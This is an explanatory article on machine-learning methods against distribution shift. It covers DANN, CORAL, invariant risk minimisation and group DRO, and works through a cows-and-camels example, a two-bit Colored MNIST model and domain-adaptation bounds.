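# Invariant risk minimisation, DANN, CORAL and group DRO: training methods against distribution shift

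## Distribution shift, environments and a small worked example

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A model that reads medical scans well at the hospital that supplied its training data may do much worse at another hospital. Often this is because the model relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but does not elsewhere. Since about 2016, researchers have proposed training methods to address this failure. Among the best known are domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), correlation alignment (CORAL), invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). All of them use data divided by source or by group, and each is designed to keep a different property constant across those divisions.

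### Cows, camels and low training loss

The usual illustration is a model that tells cows from camels, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most cow pictures show green pasture and most camel pictures show desert. A network trained on them misclassifies cows on a sandy beach because it reached a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

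The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of a cow by the sea, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal". They then measured the effect with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to count wildlife. A network trained on pictures from ten cameras in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras and 41.04% of pictures from nine other cameras, although the species and the region were the same. Cropping every picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate still more than doubled on the other cameras,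 so the background cannot explain all of the increase.

Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using the background. Suppose 90% of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A rule based only on the ground is then right for 90% of the pictures. If the animal's shape is sometimes hard to make out, the ground adds information, so the classifier with the lowest average loss uses both.

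*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives two reasons why a model may rely on the background even when shape alone determines the label, both worked out for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. The first is geometric. Given unlimited time on data that a line can separate, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still keeps every training point at least a set distance from the boundary. On two standard image datasets, the size of those weights grew with the number of training examples, possibly because larger samples contain harder cases. If most pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, and a minority show cows on sand or camels on grass, classifying them all by shape takes large weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using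 the background for the majority and putting only enough weight on shape to classify the minority correctly. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for the full dataset. The weight on a background feature coded as ±1 is then at least 1 − 2√r. As the minority shrinks, r falls towards 0 and this lower bound rises towards 1.

The other mechanism is statistical, and it operates even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the background. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps move each weight in proportion to the average of label times feature. If the background agrees with the label in a share p of the pictures, that average is 2p − 1, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 0.8 for p = 0.9. Later steps could remove the weight, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the output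 declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started from a balanced dataset and copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying added no new points and so left the geometry unchanged, but the networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

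Larger models with far more training data still show something like the cow problem. CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, are the usual test case. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in typical and unusual habitats (polar bears on grass, for instance). It reports that CLIP models do decently in the typical habitats and significantly worse in the unusual ones. Part of that drop has a cause other than the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), replacing the background with grey and cropping to the animal left the gap for two of the larger CLIP models almost unchanged, at around 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also treats the dataset as partly a split between easy and hard pictures, but still counts backgrounds as a dominant source of spurious correlations in such models.

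### Environments, risk and the worst case

An environment, or domain, is one source or condition of data collection, such as a camera, hospital or country, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. In the version of the cow example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to motivate their method, 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one environment and 90% in a second. Cows and grass are strongly associated in both, but the proportion varies. Shuffling the two datasets together, which is common practice, discards the information about this variation.

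The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from environment e.

The loss function ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. The full distribution isn't available, so training uses the average loss over a finite sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the data from all training environments, ignores which environment each example came from, and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. This is ordinary training, and it is the baseline for every method described here.

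We can write the predictor as f = w ∘ Φ, where the representation Φ turns an input into features and the head w turns those features into a prediction. In an image classifier, Φ is typically every layer except the last, and w is the last layer. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes from one environment to another.

Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a worst case: find the f that minimises

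max Rₑ(f), with e ranging over all environments, seen and unseen.

They use "all" broadly enough to include environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. An average over future environments would be a less demanding target, but it assumes that the training environments are a fair sample of the future ones. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this is hard to believe of the common benchmarks, which have three or four training environments. It is more plausible when there are many. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, treat each of 1,481 human annotators as an environment and aim at the average. No one can compute the worst case over unseen environments, so every method has to replace it with something measurable on the training environments.

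In domain adaptation, the trainer has labelled data from the training environments and some data, usually unlabelled, from the target environment. In domain generalisation, the trainer has no data from the target environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls domain generalisation the best approximation to real prediction problems, because differences between training and use tend to be unforeseen. For a new camera trap, adaptation means having a few weeks of its unlabelled pictures before training, while generalisation means that the model must work on the day the biologists switch the camera on.

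### Kinds of shift

Both settings require some assumption about how the environments relate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Unlabelled pictures from the new environment would look like the old ones, so no algorithm could detect the change from them. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what stays the same between environments.

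Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. This happens when a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. During a flu outbreak, for example, flu becomes more common but produces the same symptoms as before. The probability of flu given a cough therefore rises, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) notes, but this change in P(Y|X) comes only from the prevalence of the disease, which an analyst can estimate.

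The standard corrections for covariate shift and label shift reweight the training examples. If q is the training distribution and p the target, each example gets the weight p(x)/q(x) under covariate shift and p(y)/q(y) under label shift. Unlabelled target data is enough to estimate the weights. The covariate shift correction fails if the target contains inputs that had zero probability in training, such as cartoons when the training distribution includes only photos, because there are no such examples to reweight.

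The hardest kind of shift is a change in P(Y|X), where the same input calls for a different answer. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about old people's appearance that two of five annotators rated very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is an environment, no single label is right in all of them. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 86,000 model configurations to examine natural shifts in five tabular datasets. It found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common type, whereas benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift.

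On the whole, P(Y|X) does not change when the cow is on a beach, because anyone who sees the full photograph will still call the animal a cow. However, the probability of "cow" given the background alone does change. The type of shift thus depends on which features one conditions on. A model that reduces the picture to its background, Φ(X), faces a changed P(Y|Φ(X)), even though the full picture would have been enough to identify the cow.

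### The two-bit example

The methods are easiest to compare on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST out of handwritten digits. The label says whether the digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9, except that they flipped it at random in a quarter of cases, and they coloured each digit red or green in a way that tracked the label closely in training and reversed at test time. A network trained by ERM got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% at test. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this to two bits of input:

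- The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance.
- X₁, which stands for the digit, disagrees with Y with probability α.
- X₂, which stands for the colour, disagrees with Y with probability β, independently of the digit once Y is fixed.

A pair (α, β) then fully describes an environment. The training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9). The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while the colour does so 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test.

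Kamath and colleagues use the squared loss with a factor of one half, ½(f − Y)². The predictor that minimises it is the average value of Y for each combination of inputs. With the two training environments pooled in equal parts, the colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time. Take X₁ = +1 and X₂ = +1. Either Y is +1 and both bits are right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.31875, or Y is −1 and both are wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.01875. The average of Y is therefore

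(0.31875 − 0.01875) / (0.31875 + 0.01875) = 0.889.

When the bits differ, with X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1, the case Y = +1 has probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.05625 and the case Y = −1 has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.10625, so the average of Y is −0.05 / 0.1625 = −0.308. Flipping both inputs flips the sign of this average. The ERM predictor is therefore 0.889X₂ when the bits agree and 0.308X₂ when they differ. Its sign always follows the colour, and the digit affects only its magnitude.

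At test the colour is wrong 90% of the time, and so is the ERM predictor. Its loss follows from four cases, here for Y = +1 (the other half mirrors it):

| Digit | Colour | Probability at test | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.075 | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| right | wrong | 0.675 | −0.308 | 0.855 |
| wrong | right | 0.025 | 0.308 | 0.240 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.225 | −0.889 | 1.784 |

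Weighting the losses by their probabilities gives 0.985. The best predictor that uses only the digit is 0.5 times X₁, and its loss is 0.75 × ½(0.5)² + 0.25 × ½(1.5)² = 0.375 in every environment. Even a predictor that always answers 0 has a loss of only 0.5. The same sums for the training environments show why ERM nevertheless chose as it did:

| Predictor | Risk at (0.25, 0.1) | Risk at (0.25, 0.2) | Risk at (0.25, 0.9) |
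|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Digit only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ERM predictor does much better than the digit-only predictor on the training data, and it stays ahead in any new environment where β is below about 0.30. It is the better choice for someone who expects new data to resemble the training data. If β can be anything between 0 and 1, the digit-only predictor is safer, because its risk stays at 0.375 while the ERM predictor's risk climbs towards 1.087 as β approaches 1. No predictor can have a worst-case risk below 0.375, because that is the lowest risk achievable at β = 0.5, where the colour carries no information.

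Unlike in the cow photographs, P(Y|X) changes between environments in this example. When the digit is +1 and the colour −1, the chance that the label is +1 is 25% in the first training environment, 43% in the second and 96% at test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven image datasets they assembled where this happens. In the other six, a change of environment alters the pictures but probably carries no information about the correct label. A method that does well on the two bits may therefore have solved a problem that never arises with photographs.

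### Three candidates for what stays constant

Training uses only the environments β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, so a method needs some property that singles out the digit in those two. There are three main candidates. DANN and CORAL push the distribution of the features Φ(X) to be the same in every environment. IRM searches for features on which the same head w is best in every environment. Group DRO trains on the group with the highest risk Rₑ(f), and a related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in risk between environments. The digit alone satisfies all three conditions: it is +1 and −1 equally often in each environment, the best head always multiplies it by 0.5, and the risk is always 0.375. The predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies them too, so each method must also keep the loss low.

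## Matching feature distributions: DANN and CORAL

A representation Φ has an invariant feature distribution if the distribution of its features, P(Φ(X)), is the same in every environment. This condition does not involve labels, so one can check it on unlabelled data. That suits domain adaptation, the setting in which DANN and CORAL originated. Both methods add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the environments' feature distributions. DANN measures this difference by training a classifier to tell the environments apart, while CORAL compares covariance matrices.

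### The Ben-David bound

The usual justification for feature alignment is a bound on the target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, gave the first version and developed the theory in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009). Let h be a classifier that takes features as input, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates in the source (the labelled training environment) and the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

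ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + J.

D is the divergence between the two feature distributions. For any two classifiers in the class under consideration, the rate at which they disagree may differ between the source and the target. D is the largest such difference over all pairs, and it is zero if the feature distributions are identical. J is the best joint error, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single classifier can reach. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped between environments, J is 1, since any classifier that is right about a picture in one environment is wrong about it in the other.

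To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains J. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in the source. Whenever they disagree in the source, at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

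Training can reduce ε_S because the source examples have labels, and it can reduce D because D doesn't depend on labels. J depends on target labels, which the trainer does not have. D is hard to compute exactly, but Ben-David and colleagues suggested approximating it by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and converting its error rate e into a distance, 2(1 − 2e). The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes.

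### DANN

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this approximation into the training of the network itself. A DANN has three parts. The feature extractor is the representation Φ, the label predictor is the head w, and the new component is a domain classifier c, which receives the features and outputs the probability that they came from the target. In the image experiments, one training step goes as follows:

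1. Draw a batch of 128 images, half from the labelled source and half from the unlabelled target, and compute their features with Φ.
2. Pass the source features through w to get the label loss, and pass all the features through c to get the domain loss.
3. Update w to lower the label loss, and update c to lower the domain loss.
4. Update Φ to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss.

Only the last step differs from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues implemented it with a gradient reversal layer between Φ and c. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass, so the gradient makes the features less distinguishable instead of more. Standard gradient descent software then works without further changes. After training, c is no longer needed.

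The objective is

E(Φ, w, c) = L_label(w ∘ Φ) − λ [L_source(c ∘ Φ) + L_target(c ∘ Φ)],

where the terms in brackets are the domain classifier's average losses on source and target examples. Training looks for a saddle point: Φ and w minimise E, while c maximises it. The weight λ sets how much source accuracy the trainer will give up for alignment. For the bound to apply, the domain classifier must be at least as flexible as the label predictor. Otherwise the features could look alike to c and still differ in ways that affect w.

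Early in training the domain classifier is poor and its gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually in the image experiments. With p as the fraction of training completed,

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1.

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the update of Φ, while the domain classifier is trained at full weight throughout.

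The first large test used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and the task was to predict whether a review gave more than three stars. For each of the twelve ordered pairs of product types, the network had 2,000 labelled reviews of one type and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of the other. DANN beat the same network without the domain classifier on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Ganin and colleagues report a probability of 0.87 that DANN is the better method, but it raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.3%. When both networks started from features produced by a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3%. Those features had helped earlier methods adapt even though they made the product types easier to tell apart, which Ganin and colleagues acknowledge seems to contradict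 the theory.

The results on images were much stronger:

| Source | Target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | The same digits over colour photos | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | MNIST digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

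The first row is close to an ideal case for alignment. The target consists of MNIST digits blended into random patches of photographs, so the background carries no information about the digit, and discarding it does no harm. DANN failed in the reverse of the third row, from MNIST to house numbers, where it did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25%. Before adaptation, the network trained on MNIST produced clearly separate features for the two datasets, while the network trained on house numbers produced much more intermixed ones.

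Domain generalisation has no target data to align with, so the domain classifier is trained to tell the training environments apart. The hope is that features with similar distributions across these environments will also have similar distributions in a new one. The Ben-David bound does not cover this extension to a new environment, since its D is a distance to the target.

### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

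CORAL aligns features without a domain classifier. Its first version, in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), transforms fixed features before any classifier is trained, and takes four lines of MATLAB. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, explain the idea with Western films. Most people in Westerns wear hats, so a "head" feature and a "hat" feature occur together more often than in other films. If Westerns are the target domain, the source features should be given the same correlation. After rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, the method multiplies the source features by C_S^(−1/2), which removes their correlations, and then by C_T^(1/2), which introduces those of the target. C_S and C_T are the source and target covariance matrices, each with a small constant added to the diagonal so that the inverse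 exists. An ordinary classifier trained on the transformed source features can then be applied directly to the target features.

Sun and colleagues tested CORAL on pictures of ten kinds of object from four sources, adapting from one source to another in all twelve ordered pairs. Average accuracy was 46.7%, against 37.8% without adaptation and 45.9% for the best of the more complicated methods they compared. Accuracy rose most, from 56.4% to 85.9%, between two similar sources, when adapting from pictures taken with a good camera to webcam pictures.

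Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the idea into a loss for training a network. For d features with covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ in the two environments, the penalty is

‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each training step computes the covariances from the current batch and adds the penalty, times a weight, to the label loss. On its own the penalty would be useless, because a network can reduce it to zero by mapping every input to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose the weight so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

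Sun and Saenko evaluated Deep CORAL on the Office dataset, which has 31 kinds of object photographed in three settings. Over the six ordered pairs of settings, accuracy averaged 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation and 70.4% for the original CORAL on features from that network. Of the shifts that Ganin and colleagues also tried, the hardest was from Amazon pictures to webcam pictures. On that shift, Deep CORAL raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.4%, and DANN raised it from 64.2% to 73.0%. The different baselines show that the two set-ups were not the same, so we can't tell from these figures which penalty is better. Sun and Saenko also tracked the covariance distance on this shift with the penalty switched off. The distance ended up at least 100 times larger than with the penalty on, so ordinary fine-tuning had been moving the two feature distributions further apart.

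Versions of CORAL for domain generalisation differ from the original. The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) penalises differences in the means of the features as well as their covariances, and so does DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's software for comparing methods. According to the intensive-care study *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), DomainBed's version also omits the factor 1/(4d²) and covers every pair of training environments. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) averages over pairs too, but its loss uses only covariances. These differences matter when comparing results, and they make a penalty weight that works in one version a poor guide to the right weight in another.

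Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a more general measure of the same kind. It maps the features into a space of derived quantities, such as squares and products, and measures the distance between the two environments' averages in that space. A function called a kernel determines which quantities it uses. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the means. With the kernel (1 + x·y)², it also compares second-order quantities, which makes it similar to CORAL, as Sun and colleagues point out. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, give a distance of zero only if the distributions are identical. CORAL doesn't guarantee this, because two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ.

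### What alignment does to the two bits

In the two-bit example, the digit X₁ and the colour X₂ are each +1 half the time in every environment, but their joint distribution varies. Their covariance is (1 − 2 × 0.25)(1 − 2β), where β is the colour's error rate. This is 0.4 in the first training environment (β = 0.1) and 0.3 in the second (β = 0.2). The two covariance matrices therefore differ by 0.1 in both off-diagonal entries, and with d = 2 the Deep CORAL loss is (0.1² + 0.1²) / 16 = 0.00125.

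A domain classifier can use the same difference. The two bits agree in 70% of examples in the first environment and 65% in the second. The classifier does best by predicting "first" when the bits agree and "second" when they differ, which is right in (70% + 35%) / 2 = 52.5% of cases. With either bit alone, it cannot do better than 50%.

| Features kept | Best domain classifier | Deep CORAL loss | Average training risk | Risk at test |
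|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 52.5% | 0.00125 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Colour only | 50% | 0 | 0.255 | 1.305 |
| Digit only | 50% | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the choices of Φ in the last three rows make the feature distribution exactly the same in both environments. Digit and colour agree in two of the four input combinations and differ in the other two, and any group of combinations that Φ merges into one feature value must contain equal numbers of each kind. Φ can therefore merge all four, which discards both digit and colour, or merge them in pairs. There are only two ways to pair them, one of which keeps the digit and the other the colour.

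Colour has the lowest training loss of these options, so training with a strictly enforced alignment penalty selects it. Its test risk of 1.305 is worse than that of ordinary training, because the ERM predictor also uses the digit, which moderates its errors. A weak penalty does less harm. Dropping the digit raises the training risk by 0.037, so with the Deep CORAL loss it lowers the total loss only if the penalty weight exceeds about 30. Even then, if the penalty applies to features below the head, the network can reduce the penalty without dropping the digit. Halving the features and doubling the head's weights divides the covariance loss by 16 and leaves every prediction unchanged.

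Unlabelled data from the test environment would not help. The two bits agree in 30% of test examples and 67.5% of the pooled training data, so a domain classifier that sees both could tell test from training examples with 69% accuracy. This increases the penalty for keeping both bits. But the colour is still +1 half the time at test, and without labels there is no way to detect that its relationship to the label has reversed.

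### The neglected joint error

Minimising ε_S + D guarantees a low target error only if J stays small while training changes Φ. J is the lowest joint error achievable *on the features*, so it can rise if Φ discards information that a good joint classifier needs. In the two-bit example, the digit is wrong 25% of the time in both the training data and the test data, so J is 0.5 as long as Φ retains the digit. If Φ keeps only the colour, the best single rule for both environments is to predict the reverse of the colour. Its error is 0.85 in training and 0.10 at test, so J rises to 0.95. The bound still holds, but it only limits the target error of the colour rule to 0.15 + 0 + 0.95 = 1.10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that the literature often treats J as a constant.

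The damage can occur even if the only information Φ discards is which environment an input came from. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either environment. If Φ adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both feature distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target, so any classifier that uses these features is wrong about each point in exactly one environment, and a source error of zero implies a target error of 100%.

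Zhao and colleagues then proved a bound that replaces J with the average difference between the correct labels that source and target assign to the same feature value. If the same features always have the same correct label, matching the distributions and keeping the source error low is enough for low target error. Covariate shift on the original inputs does not guarantee this agreement, because it can be lost when the inputs are mapped to features. How often that happens in real networks has to be measured. DANN's 24-point gain on digits overlaid on photographs shows that alignment can put most images on the right side of the decision boundary, but without target labels a trainer cannot directly check whether it has.

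### Unequal class proportions

A different problem arises when some classes are more common in one environment than in another. The argument has three steps:

1. The head computes its predictions from the features. If the feature distribution is the same in both environments, the model predicts each class equally often in both.
2. The true proportions of the classes differ.
3. The predicted proportions are therefore wrong in at least one environment, and every mismatch in the proportions implies errors.

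Zhao and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and let d_Φ be the same distance between the feature distributions. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Φ, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Φ)².

Better alignment reduces d_Φ, which raises the lower bound on the total error. Zhao and colleagues proved this for two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the result to any number of classes in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*.

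In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 50% of the source data and 90% of the target data are positive. The formula gives a lower bound of about 0.07 on the sum of the two error rates, but simple counting gives a much higher one. If the model predicts "positive" for a share q of examples in both environments, its error rates add up to at least |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9|, which is never below 0.4. A model that is perfect on the source can therefore classify at most 60% of the target correctly. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the maximum at 20%, which seems to be a mistake.) If only the class proportions have changed, a good classifier trained on the source without alignment would also have worked well on the target, so alignment causes the problem here.

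Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to excessive alignment. But Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight decline on the Office data, and it became more pronounced when they turned off the domain classifier. Some of the decline that Zhao and colleagues saw may therefore be ordinary overfitting to the source.

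Unequal class proportions are hard to avoid in medicine. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes one hospital where pneumonia is the more common finding and another where enlarged hearts are more common. Matching the overall feature distributions can then match pneumonia in the first hospital with enlarged hearts in the second.

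### Causes that change distribution

The features that determine the label may be more common, or more variable, in one environment than in another, even when the relation between features and labels is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a small system of equations. The cause X₁ is normally distributed with variance σ². The label Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and X₂ is an effect of Y, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

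The best prediction from X₁ is X₁ itself in every environment. But its variance doubles from the first environment to the second, so any penalty on differences in P(Φ(X)) between environments counts against it. The same is true of every nonzero linear feature. The variance of aX₁ + bX₂ is σ²((a + b)² + b²) + b², which is the same for both values of σ² only if a and b are both zero. Strict alignment of linear features would therefore leave the model with nothing to predict from.

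Similarly, if one farm's photographs show mostly calves and another's mostly adult cattle, the distribution of animal shapes differs between the farms, and shape is what the classifier should use. The penalty acts on this difference just as it acts on differences in nuisances (lighting, background, camera), so whether feature alignment helps depends on whether the nuisances vary more between environments than the features that matter.

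### Matching within each class

The most common reply to these objections is to align the features separately for each class, so that P(Φ(X)|Y) rather than P(Φ(X)) is the same everywhere. DomainBed includes a version of DANN that does this. Aligning by class deals with unequal class proportions directly, since a hospital with more pneumonia can have more pneumonia-like features as long as its pneumonia cases resemble those elsewhere.

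It also discards the colour in the two-bit example. Among examples with Y = +1, the colour is +1 in 90% of cases in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the digit is +1 in 75% of cases in both. Any representation that retains the colour therefore incurs a penalty, and the digit gives the lowest training loss among the remaining representations.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition generalised label shift. They show that if it holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the error rate on the worst class in the source. This is because a classifier's error rate on each class is then the same in both environments, and its overall error in each environment is an average of those rates. Unlike full alignment, the condition is compatible with a perfect classifier even when class proportions differ.

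The drawback is that it requires labels in every environment. These are available in domain generalisation, but in domain adaptation the target has none. Conditional domain adversarial networks (CDAN) replace the missing labels with the model's own predictions, which they combine with the features as input to the domain classifier. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the lower bound also applies to CDAN.

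Their solution is to estimate how much more or less common each class is in the target than in the source, and to reweight the source examples before aligning. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of two classes in a balanced source, and labels 82% of target examples positive. If its error rates are the same in the target and a share s of the examples there are truly positive, it will label a share 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) of them positive. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives s = 0.9. Positive source examples then get the weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negative ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added such weights to DANN, CDAN and a third method, and report that the weighted versions improved on the originals, with the largest gains where the class proportions differed most.

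The procedure is somewhat circular, because the estimate is valid only if the features already match within each class, which is what alignment is meant to achieve. Aligning the target with the reweighted source also guarantees this match only under a further assumption, for instance that the classes form clusters that do not overlap in feature space. The two-bit example violates that assumption, since a quarter of the digits have the wrong label. With unlabelled test data, the estimated weights would all be 1, because the labels are balanced in both environments. The method would then reduce to ordinary alignment and keep the colour.

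Cao and colleagues work in domain generalisation, where every training environment has labels. They encourage the average prediction for each class to be the same across environments, rather than aligning P(X). Averaging within each environment before comparing them prevents those with the most examples from dominating.

Class-conditional matching can also reject useful features, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. Suppose the label is generated from the digit, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and the digit is +1 in half the examples in one environment and 80% in the other. Among examples labelled +1, the digit is then +1 in 75% of cases in the first environment and in 0.6/0.65 = 92% in the second. Matching would therefore reject the digit, whether done within classes or overall. Arjovsky and colleagues show that when labels are noisy and only P(X) changes, class-conditional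 matching rules out every informative representation for almost any pair of input distributions. Yet the digit should lead to the same prediction in both environments, because the label agrees with it 75% of the time in each. Neither form of matching tests whether P(Y|Φ(X)), the probability of the label given the features, stays constant in this way.

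## Keeping the best classifier the same: invariant risk minimisation

Before anyone applied the idea to neural networks, statisticians could already test whether P(Y|Φ(X)) is the same in every environment, but only for the simple case in which Φ selects a subset of the measured variables. IRM uses the same criterion but learns Φ by gradient descent instead of choosing among subsets.

### Invariant causal prediction

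Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, looked for the causes of a variable Y among a list of measured variables. They used the fact that the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes does not change if an experimenter interferes with any variables other than Y. The distribution of Y given its effects, or given only some of its causes, may well change. In the linear version, Y is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and both the weights and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. The inputs can have any distribution.

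The procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, regress Y on that subset in each environment.
2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the variance of the errors differ significantly between environments.
3. Output only the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

For example, suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. With plenty of data, the regressions come out as follows:

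| Variables used | First environment | Second environment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 11 | error variance 21 | rejected |
| X₁ | X₁, error variance 1 | the same | kept |
| X₂ | 0.917X₂ | 0.955X₂ | rejected |
| Both | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, error variance 0.5 | the same | kept |

The effect X₂ survives in the last row because nothing has disturbed how Y produces it. Step 3 removes it because the subset containing only X₁ also passed.

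Taking the intersection of the accepted subsets gives the method its guarantee. If the test wrongly rejects a subset at most 5% of the time, it accepts the true set of causes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it does, everything in the intersection is a true cause. The output can be empty, and with a single environment it normally is, because the empty subset passes. More environments lead to more rejections and so to a larger output. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the causes if, for instance, there is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y.

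They illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied significantly more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, which ruled out the empty subset. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only YPL273W passed.

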